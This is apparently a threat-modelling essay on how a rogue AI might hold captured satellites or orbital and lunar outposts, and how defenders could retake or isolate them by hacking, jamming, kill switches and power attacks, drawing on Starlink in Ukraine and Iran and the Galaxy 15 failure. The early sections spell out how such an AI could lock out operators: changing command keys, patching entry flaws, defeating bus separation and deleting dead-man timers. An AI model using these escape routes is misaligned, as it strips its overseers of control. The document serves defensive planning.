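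### What the AI could do about it

The AI would probably start by changing the keys that the satellites use to check commands. The satellites would then reject the original operator's instructions, and authentication would protect the AI as well as it had protected the owner. Strong authentication with no emergency reset makes a stolen satellite as hard to recover as it was to steal.

It could then fix the flaws it knew about, starting with the one it had used to get in. When Willbold's team reported the vulnerabilities to the satellites' owners, the ESTCube-1 team promised to fix its problems in the next satellite, while the other two teams acknowledged the reports and then stopped replying. A capable AI would have no reason to wait for the next satellite. It could check its code all day, and it would need to find only the flaws its opponents could reach.

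If the AI still considered itself vulnerable, it could close the command receiver, because nobody can hack a computer that accepts no messages. This would be a serious drawback for an AI that needs Earth, since it would also lose any messages from its helpers on that channel. It might avoid this by switching the receiver on only at prearranged times, or by using laser links between satellites, which are very hard to intercept or imitate from the ground. With these links, a constellation might need only one satellite that received messages from Earth.

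How quickly people lost their early advantage would depend mainly on which parts of the spacecraft's software the AI could rewrite. If the startup software is in memory that nobody can change, a reset will undo any changes the AI makes to lock operators out, provided that it cannot block the reset signal. If all the software is rewritable, which makes it easier for operators to fix mistakes, a few hours of undisturbed control could be enough for the AI to shut people out permanently. Nobody has tested either case against an opponent that fought back.

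Designers of an orbital data centre could give the satellite's bus its own small computer, which would take orders only from Earth and have no link by which the payload could command it. People could then order the bus to cut power to an AI running on the chips. To protect itself, the AI would have to break into the control centre on the ground, as the Viasat attackers broke into theirs, and people could shut that centre down. The separation costs little compared with the chips, but operators may not want it because they would like onboard software to steer the satellite and manage its power without waiting for the ground. That software requires the same link that an AI would need to command the bus.

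### How far skill at hacking would carry over to spacecraft

An AI trying to capture satellites would probably start by attacking systems on the ground, as human hackers do. In August 2026, TechRadar's *NASA's ground control software has a worrying security flaw* reported that a critical weakness in a browser-based version of a NASA toolkit might have let outsiders reach spacecraft.

The software on the spacecraft would be harder to attack. Standard analysis tools hardly supported OPS-SAT's processor, so Willbold's team had to write an emulator. Satellite programs are also often custom-made and poorly documented. These obstacles would slow both people and AI, but an AI that could read machine code quickly would lose less time to them. People could use their own AI models to search a captured satellite's software for a way back in, but a flaw would only be useful if the satellite was still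 receiving their signals.

Either side might also attack the cryptography. A command link is only as secure as its cryptographic algorithms and the software that implements them, and an operator may be unable to replace an algorithm built into the hardware. Willbold and colleagues point to published weaknesses in libCSP, a free communications library popular with builders of small satellites. One of these weaknesses could let an attacker record a valid message and send it again.

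An AI could use a weakness in the cryptography to capture satellites, and people could use the same weakness to get them back. The AI would probably gain more, because it could fix the weakness as soon as it was in control, while human operators would each have to find the time and money to do so.

### Striking back through captured satellites

Any attempt to retake the satellites would also have to allow for what the AI might do with them in the meantime. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by a writer with a background in space science, examines how much power a superintelligent AI could gain from satellites alone. The author supposes that the AI has hacked several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. In this scenario, the AI has no robots, factories or human agents on the ground, and can do only simple things online. The author excludes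 well-protected military satellites because they would be too hard to capture.

Such an AI could take over television broadcasts and interfere with satellite navigation and the precise time signals that phone networks and stock exchanges use. It could also combine pictures and radio measurements from many satellites to watch ports, factories and troops, then use what it learned to trade shares or blackmail officials. The author thinks it would do best by staying hidden, because open attacks would show everyone which satellites it controlled.

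The author concludes that the AI could easily cause wide disruption, but could coerce people only to a limited extent and could not gain lasting control. Losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. Less than 5% of the world's communications travel by satellite. Good atomic clocks can keep phone networks and exchanges in step for months without GPS, and aircraft in the United States can still use radio beacons on the ground. The AI's position would only get worse, because people could repair or replace what they had lost, while the AI could not launch new satellites.

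That seems right for the AI in this scenario, but two of the assumptions favour the human defenders. One is that the AI has nothing on the ground. An AI with copies in data centres, money and human helpers could use a navigation failure as cover for something else, just as Russia used the Viasat attack to cover an invasion. The other is that defenders could trace the captured satellites back to ground stations and turn those off. Turning off the stations would not work once the AI had moved control onto the satellites.

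The author may also overestimate the AI's ability to disrupt navigation. A satellite can only transmit on the frequencies its hardware was made for, and most broadband and camera satellites have no transmitter near the GPS frequencies. An AI would therefore need to capture the right kind of satellite, not just a lot of them. One suitable satellite could evidently affect a large part of a continent. *Mystery GPS outages traced to Russian satellite* (Tucker, 2026) reported that occasional ten-second bursts of radio energy from a Russian satellite had knocked out receivers from Romania to Greenland.

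Collisions are the more serious threat, because their effects would last. Willbold and colleagues point out that someone who seized a satellite with thrusters could try to crash it into another, and that the fragments could hit more. Moonlighter's makers gave it no propulsion for this reason. Starlink alone has thousands of satellites with thrusters. An AI with an outpost in the same orbits would endanger that outpost by causing a collision, so it might threaten one without wanting to carry it out. The threat would be more believable if the AI's chips were on the Moon or in a much higher orbit.

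Governments could take away some of this leverage before they tried to cut an AI off. The forum's author recommends putting backup clocks in mobile phone base stations, which depend on GPS more heavily than stock exchanges or the power grid do. The clocks are affordable and would also help in an ordinary GPS failure. No comparable precaution exists against collisions. Operators could move some healthy satellites out of the way, but only if they saw the captured ones coming and still controlled their own.

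## Jamming Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

Jamming requires only enough power at the receiver, without a stolen key or a software flaw. The best evidence of how well jamming works against a modern constellation comes from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite broadband network in low Earth orbit. Russia has interfered with Starlink terminals in Ukraine since 2022, and Iran began a jamming campaign against the network in January 2026.

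### How strong a jammer has to be

Engineers use the jam-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the jamming at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there:

J/S = (PⱼGⱼ / PₛGₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)² × (Rⱼ / Rₛ)

The letter j marks the jammer and s marks the wanted sender. P is the transmitter's power, and G is its antenna's gain, or how tightly the antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver. Each distance d is squared because a radio signal spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts its strength to a quarter. R is how strongly the receiving antenna picks up signals from each direction. A dish pointed at the sender picks up very little from the side.

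An ordinary link starts to fail when the ratio approaches 1. The numbers vary so widely that engineers express them in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred and 60 dB a factor of a million.

On a downlink, the receiver is on Earth, so a jammer can be much closer to it than the transmitter is. Suppose a satellite 550 km up and an outpost on the Moon, 384,400 km away, transmit with the same power and antenna gain. The Moon is about 700 times farther away, so its signal arrives about 490,000 times weaker, a difference of 57 dB. If a jammer with the same power and gain is 10 km from the receiving dish, and the dish picks up signals from the side a million times more weakly than signals from the front, the jamming would be about 1/330 as strong as the satellite's signal, too weak to matter, but about 1,500 times stronger than the signal from the Moon. The outpost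 could recover some of this with better antennas. For example, a dish ten times as wide gains 20 dB, but the jamming would still be about 15 times stronger than the outpost's signal, and the jammer's operators could also buy a bigger transmitter.

On an uplink, the receiver is in space, so a jammer on the ground gains little by being closer to it than the legitimate station is. Two stations 100 km apart are almost equally far from a satellite overhead, and any two stations on the side of the Earth that faces the Moon differ in their distance from it by less than 2%. The outcome depends on each side's transmitter power and antenna size, and on where the satellite's antenna is pointing. *Optimal Satellite Maneuvers for Spaceborne Jamming Attacks* (2025) simulates a 300 kg jamming satellite that manoeuvres near a target 550 km up. In the simulation, the jammer gained more from moving to a better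 angle in front of the target's antenna than from getting closer. An outpost on the Moon would have trouble using angle to protect itself, because the whole Earth is only about two degrees across in its sky. Unless its radio beam was very narrow, its antenna would pick up a jammer on another continent almost as well as its own ground station.

Defenders can also jam an uplink without finding the AI's ground stations, because they only need the satellite's position, which anyone can track.

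### What limits jamming

Starlink uses narrow beams in both directions. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, explains in Pultarova and Kim's *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People* (2026) that someone trying to jam a terminal needs to know where it is, get very close and direct enough power into its antenna. Starlink's many satellites also make jamming harder. Volodymyr Stepanets, a Ukrainian who has helped the country's troops use Starlink, writes in Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* that each satellite crosses the sky in three to five minutes and that a terminal always has several in view. If one link fails, the terminal can switch to another.

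A satellite can also create a "null", a direction from which its antenna receives almost nothing. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) simulates four jamming dishes in a ring around a satellite's user. If the ring is wide, the satellite can place a null on each jammer and lose little of the user's signal. But jammers close to the user lie in almost the same direction as seen from orbit, so a single satellite cannot separate them from the user. In the simulation, the user can therefore choose among up to five satellites, while a jammer with ten times the power chooses which of them to attack.

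With frequency hopping, the sender and receiver keep changing frequency in a shared secret order. A jammer without that order must spread its power over every frequency they might use. Spreading it over eight channels cuts the power in each by 9 dB.

A sender can also slow down, which puts more energy into each bit of data. Transmitting a thousand times more slowly gains up to 30 dB. A connection that normally carries 100 megabits a second would then be too slow for a video call, but it would still carry about 12,000 characters of text a second.

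The network's layout also limits the effect of jamming, because an operator with many ground stations can route traffic away from a jammed one. Laser links between satellites are immune to radio jamming and let a satellite above a jammer pass its traffic to another satellite thousands of kilometres away.

### Russia's attempts in Ukraine

The earliest interference was with GPS. A Starlink terminal uses its position and the exact time to calculate where the next satellite will be, and it normally gets both from GPS. If a jammer drowns out GPS, the terminal has to search for satellites. If a spoofer sends false GPS signals, the terminal may miscalculate its position and aim its beam badly. Both sides have disrupted GPS along the front since 2022 to confuse each other's drones and missiles. SpaceX responded with software that lets a terminal find its position from the Starlink satellites' signals.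 Stepanets told Pultarova and Kim that users had to install the update but Ukrainians had seen good results.

It is harder to establish when attempts to jam Starlink's own signals took place. According to *Russia and China are threatening SpaceX's Starlink satellite constellation, new report finds*, leaked American military documents suggest that Russia tried to jam Starlink using at least three installations of Tobol, a system designed to protect Russian satellites from jamming. The documents do not show that it worked. Ukrainian troops noticed outages from May 2024, which officials attributed to Russian tests. By spring 2025, the Secure World Foundation judged that Russia was increasingly successful at blocking Starlink, according to Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025).

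Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's military, describes less jamming. In Defence Blog's *Ukraine hunts down Russian jammers targeting Starlink satellites*, he says that the first confirmed case was near Kharkiv in 2024, that Ukrainian forces soon found and destroyed the jammer, and that Russia made no large-scale attempt to jam Starlink again until 2026. The jamming resumed after Ukraine began using drones controlled through Starlink to attack supply lines far behind the front.

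The new jammer, Volna Kupol Garant, attacks the uplink. Starlink terminals transmit to the satellites between 14 and 14.5 gigahertz, in eight channels. The jammer has a separate dish for each channel, so it does not have to divide one transmitter's power among them. The motorised dishes follow a satellite across the sky and transmit noise at it. A full set has 12 antennas on six trailers, costs $1.5 million and disrupts terminals over about 20 square kilometres. The area is probably so small because the satellite receives through narrow beams and terminals farther away can use other satellites.

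A Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that dozens of these devices could temporarily bring down Starlink. The analysts quoted in The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026) doubt that. Withington points out that a jammer covering 20 square kilometres has a range of only 2.5 km, and that a drone can fly around that area. Covering 1,000 square kilometres would take 50 systems and cost $75 million. But two of the analysts accept that the jammer has worked on some parts of the front, and Ukrainian soldiers told the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* that such systems make Starlink less effective. Drone crews also told Reuters about jammers that could disrupt Starlink near towns and military sites, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s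 drones* (2026).

Stepanets wrote in January 2026 that nobody had shown noticeable success in suppressing a network in low Earth orbit. That claim now looks too strong for small areas, but nothing since has contradicted it for a whole region.

Jammers also attract attacks because they give off a strong signal that anyone with the right receiver can trace. Ukraine has treated them as priority targets. Its General Staff reported hitting one near Sartana, in occupied Donetsk, on the night of 8 November, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strikes Russian satellite communications jamming station, General Staff says* (2026). Russia has responded by building more jammers and hiding them better. Beskrestnov now estimates that each one covers about 25 square kilometres, according to Mukhina's *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (2026).

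### Conflicting reports from Iran

Iran's government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. Satellite was almost the only remaining way to reach the outside world. Owning a Starlink terminal is a crime in Iran, but activists estimated that the country had about 50,000 of them, nearly all smuggled in since 2022, according to Uren's *You Can't Block Space Internet* (2026).

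*Iran Disables Musk's Starlink Internet Network* (Eikdar, 2026) reported the next day that Starlink was down. On 10 January, Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, an American human rights organisation, said that some areas had lost 80% of their data packets, the small blocks in which data travels over the internet. Militarnyi traces this figure to anonymous Starlink users in Rashidi's network of activists, who were describing the worst moments in the places with the most protests. Other news outlets repeated it as if it applied to the whole country. The exiled crown prince, Reza Pahlavi, also gave a figure of 80% that day, but his was the share of contacts using Starlink who had lost access at once.

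Other estimates were lower. Brodkin (2026), in *Starlink tries to stay online in Iran as regime jams signals*, reported packet loss of 30 to 80%. Filterwatch (2026), which monitors Iran's internet, reported losses of 10 to 40%, mostly in Tehran, and none in some areas. The interference varied with the hour and the neighbourhood, and Starlink still worked. NasNet, a community of Iranian Starlink users, said that a software update had cut losses in Tehran from about 35% to about 10%, but that connections remained unstable and the government kept adapting its methods (Cockayne, 2026).

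Filterwatch is a project of the Miaan Group (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*), so its lower figures are not an independent check on Rashidi's. The services that usually measure internet blackouts could not resolve the difference either, because they can detect almost no satellite connections.

The most direct measurement comes from one terminal's internal log. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes the technology expert Nariman Gharib's published analysis of it. Over five minutes the terminal lost 20 to 22% of its packets, against less than 1% in normal use. It was receiving 18 GPS satellites clearly but had stopped relying on them. Plain jamming would have left it with few satellites or none, so spoofing is the likely explanation. The terminal's beam was pointing about one degree off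 target. It never had a stable connection in 24 minutes, though it never lost contact with the network entirely.

The log shows that spoofing was present, but direct jamming could also have contributed to the losses. The log covers only one terminal for 24 minutes, which is weak evidence about tens of thousands of others. Still, its result falls within Filterwatch's range and well below the widely cited 80%.

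Nobody outside the Iranian government knows what equipment it used. Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) cites reports of mobile military jammers similar to Russia's, which also interfered with text messages and mobile phone calls. Network specialists told Filterwatch that they also suspected portable or vehicle-mounted equipment. Withington thought GPS interference was a more likely explanation, and Stepanets found no confirmation that Iran had any of the large Russian jammers.

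Most analysts who spoke publicly concluded that the jamming had failed or had only partly worked. One of them, Rashidi, told Ruwitch (2026) that it seemed to operate "neighborhood by neighborhood" and that Iran lacked the technology to stop Starlink. The evidence supports that view. The jamming was patchy and left most users with some connection.

The effect of the jamming depended on what people wanted to send. Losing 40% of packets can make a video call impossible, but a short message needs only one copy to get through. If each packet independently has an 80% chance of being lost, sending it 20 times gives a 99% chance that at least one copy arrives. Real losses come in bursts, so a sender might have to wait for a gap. Even so, the worst loss rate reported from Iran would not have isolated an AI that only needed to exchange text with its helpers.

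### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran cut off the internet again. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates the main shutdown from 1 March to 26 May, or 86 days.

Reports about Starlink in this period contradict each other. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), which covers the first week, found no direct jamming of Starlink in Iran over two days. GPS spoofing continued across the country but had little or no serious effect on Starlink users, perhaps because their terminals now had SpaceX's update. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* says that Iran disrupted Starlink connectivity "by up to 80%" in the region between 28 February and 30 April. It also reports interference with the satellite navigation of 1,100 ships near the Strait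 of Hormuz.

Both could be true if heavy jamming began after the two days Filterwatch covered. But the article does not explain whether the 80% refers to packets, users or places, or how anyone measured it. "Up to" also means the figure is at most a peak. Filterwatch's finding is narrower and has a clearer basis, since the group was in contact with people using the terminals.

Iran's police may have disrupted Starlink use more than its jammers did. They had raided homes and flown drones over houses to look for dishes. During the war fewer terminals got into the country, and the price of some reached $4,000, about twice the price earlier that month. In response, some users set up servers at home that let friends and relatives share their Starlink connection over Iran's domestic network. Filterwatch thinks this could multiply the reach of one terminal by up to 20. A rogue AI's helpers could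 do the same over the ordinary internet, so a single station the defenders had missed could reconnect the AI to all its helpers.

### When the operator refuses service

SpaceX cut Russian troops off from Starlink in a few days, something Russia's jammers had failed for years to do to Ukrainian troops. The Russians had been using smuggled terminals, and from January 2026 they were fitting large numbers of them to attack drones. In early February SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist that allowed only verified terminals to work in Ukraine.

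The sources date the block differently, most likely because SpaceX acted in stages. The Institute for the Study of War puts it on 1 February, whereas OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, says that on 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine. There is no doubt that the company acted. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that its steps against unauthorised Russian use "have worked", according to The Washington Times (2026). Russian military bloggers complained about the loss, and the television host Vladimir Solovyov threatened strikes on Starlink's factories and satellites, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*.

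The military effect is less certain, though losing Starlink clearly hurt the Russian army. According to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian command had suffered and attacks had decreased in some areas. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. But OSW recorded Russian advances in several places at about the same time, and other factors may have contributed to Ukraine's success.

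An operator has several advantages over a jammer. It does not need to find the terminals, because they identify themselves when they connect. It can cut off a whole country at little cost while leaving approved users connected, and it needs no jamming transmitter that the other side could bomb. It can also target particular sites. SpaceX disabled 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds in South-East Asia, though Uren notes that it did so only after a US congressional committee announced an investigation.

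Ukraine discovered the drawback in October 2026, when its troops found that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, had stopped working properly on fast-moving drones. The service recovered, but in November the limit returned, and terminals moving faster than 161 km/h lost their connection along the entire front and over occupied territory, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough to catch some Russian jet-powered drones. In October, at least, Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell only modestly, from 77% to about 74%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026).

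SpaceX told Ukraine that it had imposed no deliberate restriction and that the problem was technical. Zelensky did not believe this, according to Militarnyi's *SpaceX Cited Technical Reasons for Starshield Restrictions on Ukraine* (2026). He also could not find out who controlled Starshield. The US secretary of state had told him that the American government largely did, but later explanations suggested that SpaceX might have made the decision itself. Governments that planned to have a company cut off a rogue AI would want to settle who controls the service, and whether they have the legal authority to order the cutoff, before an emergency.

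If an AI depended on Starlink to reach its helpers, SpaceX could disconnect their terminals once someone had identified them. Ukraine could build its whitelist because military commanders knew which terminals were theirs. Finding an AI's helpers among millions of ordinary customers would be much harder, especially if they used accounts in other people's names. If the AI had captured Starlink itself, it would decide which terminals could connect, and people would have to resort to jamming.

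### What jamming could do to a foothold

No one has jammed a satellite network controlled by an AI, so the rest is inference from radio physics and these two campaigns.

Jamming a captured constellation would be very difficult. A satellite 550 km up is visible from only about 4% of the Earth's surface at a time. Keeping it in view of a jammer throughout its orbits would take more than 25 sites, some of them at sea, and each site would need a separate dish for every satellite overhead. If the satellites had laser links to each other, a single gap in this coverage would be enough to keep the constellation in contact with the ground.

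An orbital data centre might have far fewer satellites than Starlink, but it would not need a fast connection. Forethought expects such data centres mostly to run finished AI models, at least early on, because bandwidth between satellites is limited and training new models requires moving far more data between chips. An AI that was only thinking and sending instructions could get by on very small amounts of text. Iran's results suggest that moderate jamming would slow such a link without cutting it. To isolate the AI, defenders would need to keep the ratio of noise to signal high at every antenna it could use, with hardly any gaps.

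An outpost on the Moon would be easier to jam. About half the Earth faces the Moon at any time, so three or four well-spaced sites could keep powerful jamming dishes pointed at the outpost day and night. If the outpost's antenna picked up signals from most of the Earth, it would have trouble shutting out the jammers. The outpost could avoid radio jamming by communicating with lasers, but clouds can block them.

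Jamming the uplink would stop the AI from receiving anything from Earth, but it could still transmit, and anyone with a suitable dish could pick up its instructions. To block those, defenders would have to find the AI's helpers and jam the downlink near each receiver. One-way instructions are less useful to an AI than a conversation because it could not learn whether anyone had carried them out, but they could still be enough to release a prepared plan or send money to a waiting accomplice.

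Defenders would block their own commands if they jammed the frequency those commands used. This would matter little if the AI had already changed the satellites' keys, because the satellites would reject those commands anyway. If some satellites still obeyed their owners, it would make more sense to jam only the downlinks, or to pause the uplink jamming at secret times so the owners could send commands. The AI's helpers could use the same pauses if they discovered the schedule.

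The defenders' jammers might last much longer than Russia's, because an AI without weapons on Earth could not send drones to destroy them. The AI might try to hack the jammers, or persuade the public that the jamming was doing more harm than good. That argument could gain support if the jamming also disrupted phones or other satellites for months. Copies of the AI on Earth would keep working while cut off from the outpost, and could resume contact within minutes of the defenders switching off the last jammer.

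## Galaxy 15: the satellite that ignored commands until its battery ran out

A satellite can keep running after its command link is cut. In 2010 the television satellite Galaxy 15 ran for more than eight months after its owner, Intelsat, lost the ability to command it. Nobody had hacked or jammed it, but it is the nearest real precedent for a working spacecraft that does not respond to its operator's commands.

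### Eight months out of control

The American company Orbital Sciences built Galaxy 15, which relayed television channels across North America from geostationary orbit. *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010) dates the failure to 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, 48 minutes after a large disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field. From then on, the satellite neither responded to commands nor reported its condition. Its antennas still pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun, so it went on relaying whatever signals reached it. But its operator, Intelsat, could no longer order it to fire its thrusters to hold its position, so it drifted slowly east along the equator.

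Customers still had service, so Intelsat did not at first consider the fault very serious. It moved a spare satellite into place and tried to make Galaxy 15 manoeuvre or switch off its relay equipment. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands. When none worked, the company sent a stronger signal meant to overload the satellite's power system and force a shutdown, but that also failed. On 4 May, Intelsat announced that Galaxy 15 was too close to AMC 11, a satellite belonging to the rival operator SES, for any more attempts.

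Galaxy 15 was worse than a dead satellite, which would have been only an obstacle. It could pick up signals intended for a neighbour and rebroadcast them on the same frequencies. Orbital slots over North America are about two degrees apart, and Galaxy 15 passed through those of about 15 satellites. Each time, engineers rerouted the neighbour's signals, often through a 19-metre dish in Maryland that could aim very precisely at one satellite. SpaceNews reported in January 2011 that Galaxy 15 had twice come within 0.4 degrees of another satellite without causing any major disturbance.

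The drift did some harm. It took Galaxy 15's aircraft navigation equipment too far east to serve Alaska. According to Secure World Foundation (2011), an American weather data feed also failed briefly on 6 December. But Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* (2011) reported that the episode cost Intelsat less than $1 million, apart from thousands of hours of staff time.

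### Waiting for the battery to drain

After Intelsat's commands failed, it had to wait for the satellite to lose its aim. A satellite like Galaxy 15 turns by changing the speed of heavy wheels inside its body. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the rest of the satellite turns in the other. Sunlight pushing on the large solar panels would gradually twist the satellite out of position, so the wheels keep speeding up to cancel the twist until they reach their top speed, or saturate. Operators normally prevent this by firing thrusters to hold the satellite steady while the wheels slow down. Without those firings, the satellite would turn away from the Earth, its panels would turn away from the Sun, and its battery would drain.

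Intelsat expected this to happen in the summer, but the satellite was still running in October. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites broadcasting ability* (2010) explained that time spent in the Earth's shadow had slowed the process, presumably because sunlight does not push on the panels there.

Galaxy 15 lost power gradually. On 17 December, it pointed away from the Earth for long enough to run its battery down to 20%, and its relay equipment shut off, according to a December 2010 report in SpaceNews. About 12 hours later it was pointing at the Earth again. It then kept turning away and back, spending about ten minutes longer pointing away each day. On 22 December, Tobias Nassif, Intelsat's vice president for satellite operations and engineering, thought a complete shutdown was still weeks off. The battery ran out the next day, 262 days after the failure.

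Losing power reset Galaxy 15's command unit, as its designers had intended, and the satellite soon began accepting commands, according to Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. By then its panels had drifted back to face the Sun, according to TV Technology's *Galaxy 15 Successfully Rebooted*. Intelsat put it in safe mode, the minimal state in which a spacecraft keeps itself powered and waits for instructions. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, dates the reset to 17 December, but he probably means the day the relay equipment shut off. Intelsat later confirmed that the satellite had recovered all its functions.

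Intelsat and Orbital Sciences knew this satellite better than anyone and faced no adversary, but their forecast was still wrong by almost four months. Governments trying to predict when a rogue AI's outpost would fail might know far less about its hardware, and the AI would be working to keep the outpost running.

### Solar storm or faulty firmware

Two weeks after the failure, Orbital Sciences suggested that a solar storm had caused it. In January 2011, Nassif instead blamed an electrostatic discharge, a spark from built-up static electricity. He said it had upset the firmware (the software built into a device) in the satellite's command equipment. He told SpaceNews that investigators had "ruled out any activity from the sun". In Next TV's report, he was more cautious and said only that nobody had directly linked the failure to a solar flare.

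Later research suggests that both explanations were partly right. *Space weather conditions during the Galaxy 15 spacecraft anomaly* (Loto'aniu, Singer and colleagues, 2016) describes a chip in the communications unit that locked up during an electrical discharge. It also reports that the satellite was probably passing through the most severe conditions since its launch. A sudden change in the Earth's magnetic field had flung energetic particles at the satellite, and these most likely helped to build up the charge that led to the discharge.

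Investigators took about nine months to settle on a discharge as the cause, and did so only after recovering the satellite. While Galaxy 15 was still adrift, The Space Review warned that uncertainty about the cause of such a failure could raise tensions if a government assumed that someone had attacked its satellite. A satellite captured by a rogue AI could look much the same at first, transmitting normally but ignoring its owner. Its movement would be a clue, because a satellite cannot hold its position for long unless a person or software steers it. But an AI that wanted people to suspect a fault could let the satellite drift.

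### A timer that switched off the payload

Intelsat and Orbital Sciences wrote three software patches for Galaxy 15 and its sister satellites. The patches were mainly meant to keep a satellite responsive after a similar discharge and to switch off its payload if certain commands from the ground did not arrive for 21 days. Intelsat sent them to the sister satellites in October 2010, before it had regained control of Galaxy 15.

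Intelsat lost command of Galaxy 15 again on 10 August 2022, regained it on 14 August and lost it the next day, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reports that the company concluded space weather had probably locked up both of the satellite's command units. The patches had not kept the satellite responsive, but the timer worked. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) reports that the payload switched off on 31 August, three weeks after the 10 August failure, whereas in 2010 it had stayed on for more than eight months.

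The timer is a simple version of the dead man's switch that Leicht wants on orbital data centres. Intelsat could add it by radio when the satellite was about five years old because it was software, whereas a switch made of separate circuits has to be installed before launch. But an AI in control of the satellite's main computer could delete the software, or supply the commands that keep the timer from running out.

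Even if the AI could not reach the timer, someone would have to choose the length of the countdown. A longer countdown would give the owner of a healthy data centre more time to find and stop a hostile jammer before the chips switched off, but it would also give a rogue AI more time to act.

### Attacking a spacecraft's power

Galaxy 15 recovered because losing power reset its electronics without ruining them. Defenders might try to cause such a reset on purpose, and they could cut off or misuse a spacecraft's power in several ways without breaking it apart.

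Attackers could turn the target's solar panels away from the Sun, which usually requires control of the bus computer. The Thales team that hacked OPS-SAT gained enough control to turn it away from its normal direction. Another spacecraft might also grab the target and turn it without access to its software, though a target that could fire its thrusters would be hard to catch. The Space Review called for companies and governments to develop spacecraft that could service others in orbit, but warned that the same technology had military uses. If the battery and electronics survive the cold and the loss of power, the owner can undo the attack by pointing the panels back at the Sun. The satellite may also turn back by itself, as Galaxy 15 did.

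Overloading the power supply might require only a powerful antenna. A communications satellite amplifies the signals it receives, so a stronger signal could make its amplifiers draw more power, and Intelsat's attempt presumably relied on this. A stronger signal would do little to an orbital data centre, because its chips' power use doesn't depend on radio signals. Someone with an account on the data centre could give the chips more work, but a well-designed power supply limits how much they can draw. An overload might burn out parts permanently, or it might only trip a protective circuit that the owner could reset.

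To drain the battery, an attacker must control what the spacecraft switches on while its solar panels are in the dark. Many spacecraft protect themselves by turning off equipment when the battery is low, as Galaxy 15 did at 20%. An AI could go further and shut down nearly all its chips. A battery that runs the whole spacecraft for 30 minutes would last about 50 hours at 1% of the normal load. Recharging normally reverses the attack, but a very deep discharge can ruin lithium-ion cells.

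Corrupting the power software requires the deepest access, because the attacker must reach the programs that control charging and decide which equipment gets electricity. On some spacecraft, fixed circuits do part of this work, and a software attack cannot change them. The owner can reload damaged software if the command link still works, but an overcharged battery may be beyond repair. If the battery bursts, it can scatter debris, which the defenders were trying to avoid.

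Most of these attacks require access to the bus, and anyone with that access could usually just switch the payload off. Attacking the power would make more sense if the AI could immediately switch it back on, or if the defenders expected to lose access within minutes.

### How long satellites can run without the ground

American military planners worried about the opposite problem, that an enemy might destroy their ground stations and leave their satellites unattended. In a study for the US Air Force that began in 1980, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) warned that satellites needed considerable maintenance from the ground, which hostile acts could interrupt.

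*Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft* (Marshall, 1981) set targets for satellites that would launch in the late 1980s. The satellites were meant to work at full performance for 60 days after their last update from the ground, and for up to six months with some acceptable loss of performance. These targets corresponded to about level 5 on the paper's 0-to-10 scale of independence from the ground. A satellite at that level could carry out a programme loaded in advance and switch to spare parts when something failed.

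Existing designs fell well short. *Assessment of Autonomous Options for the DSCS III Satellite System* (Pivirotto, 1981) found that a military communications satellite about to make its first flight could not meet even the 60-day target. Its autonomy averaged about level 2 or 3. It could keep itself pointed and control much of its own power and temperature, partly through fixed circuits. But ground controllers made almost all the decisions about faults and spare parts, and they directed every manoeuvre to keep it in its slot, sometimes every few days.

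Pivirotto's team found that the equipment needed for 60 days of independence would also be enough for six months. It would add roughly 55 to 131 kg to a satellite that weighed up to 860 kg without fuel. Most of the work would go into new sensors and more computing power. The most capable version needed only about a quarter of a megabyte of active memory. An orbital data centre would have far more, so a lack of computing power would not stop an AI from taking over the ground crew's work. It would still need a connection to the bus, along with working sensors, thrusters and spare parts.

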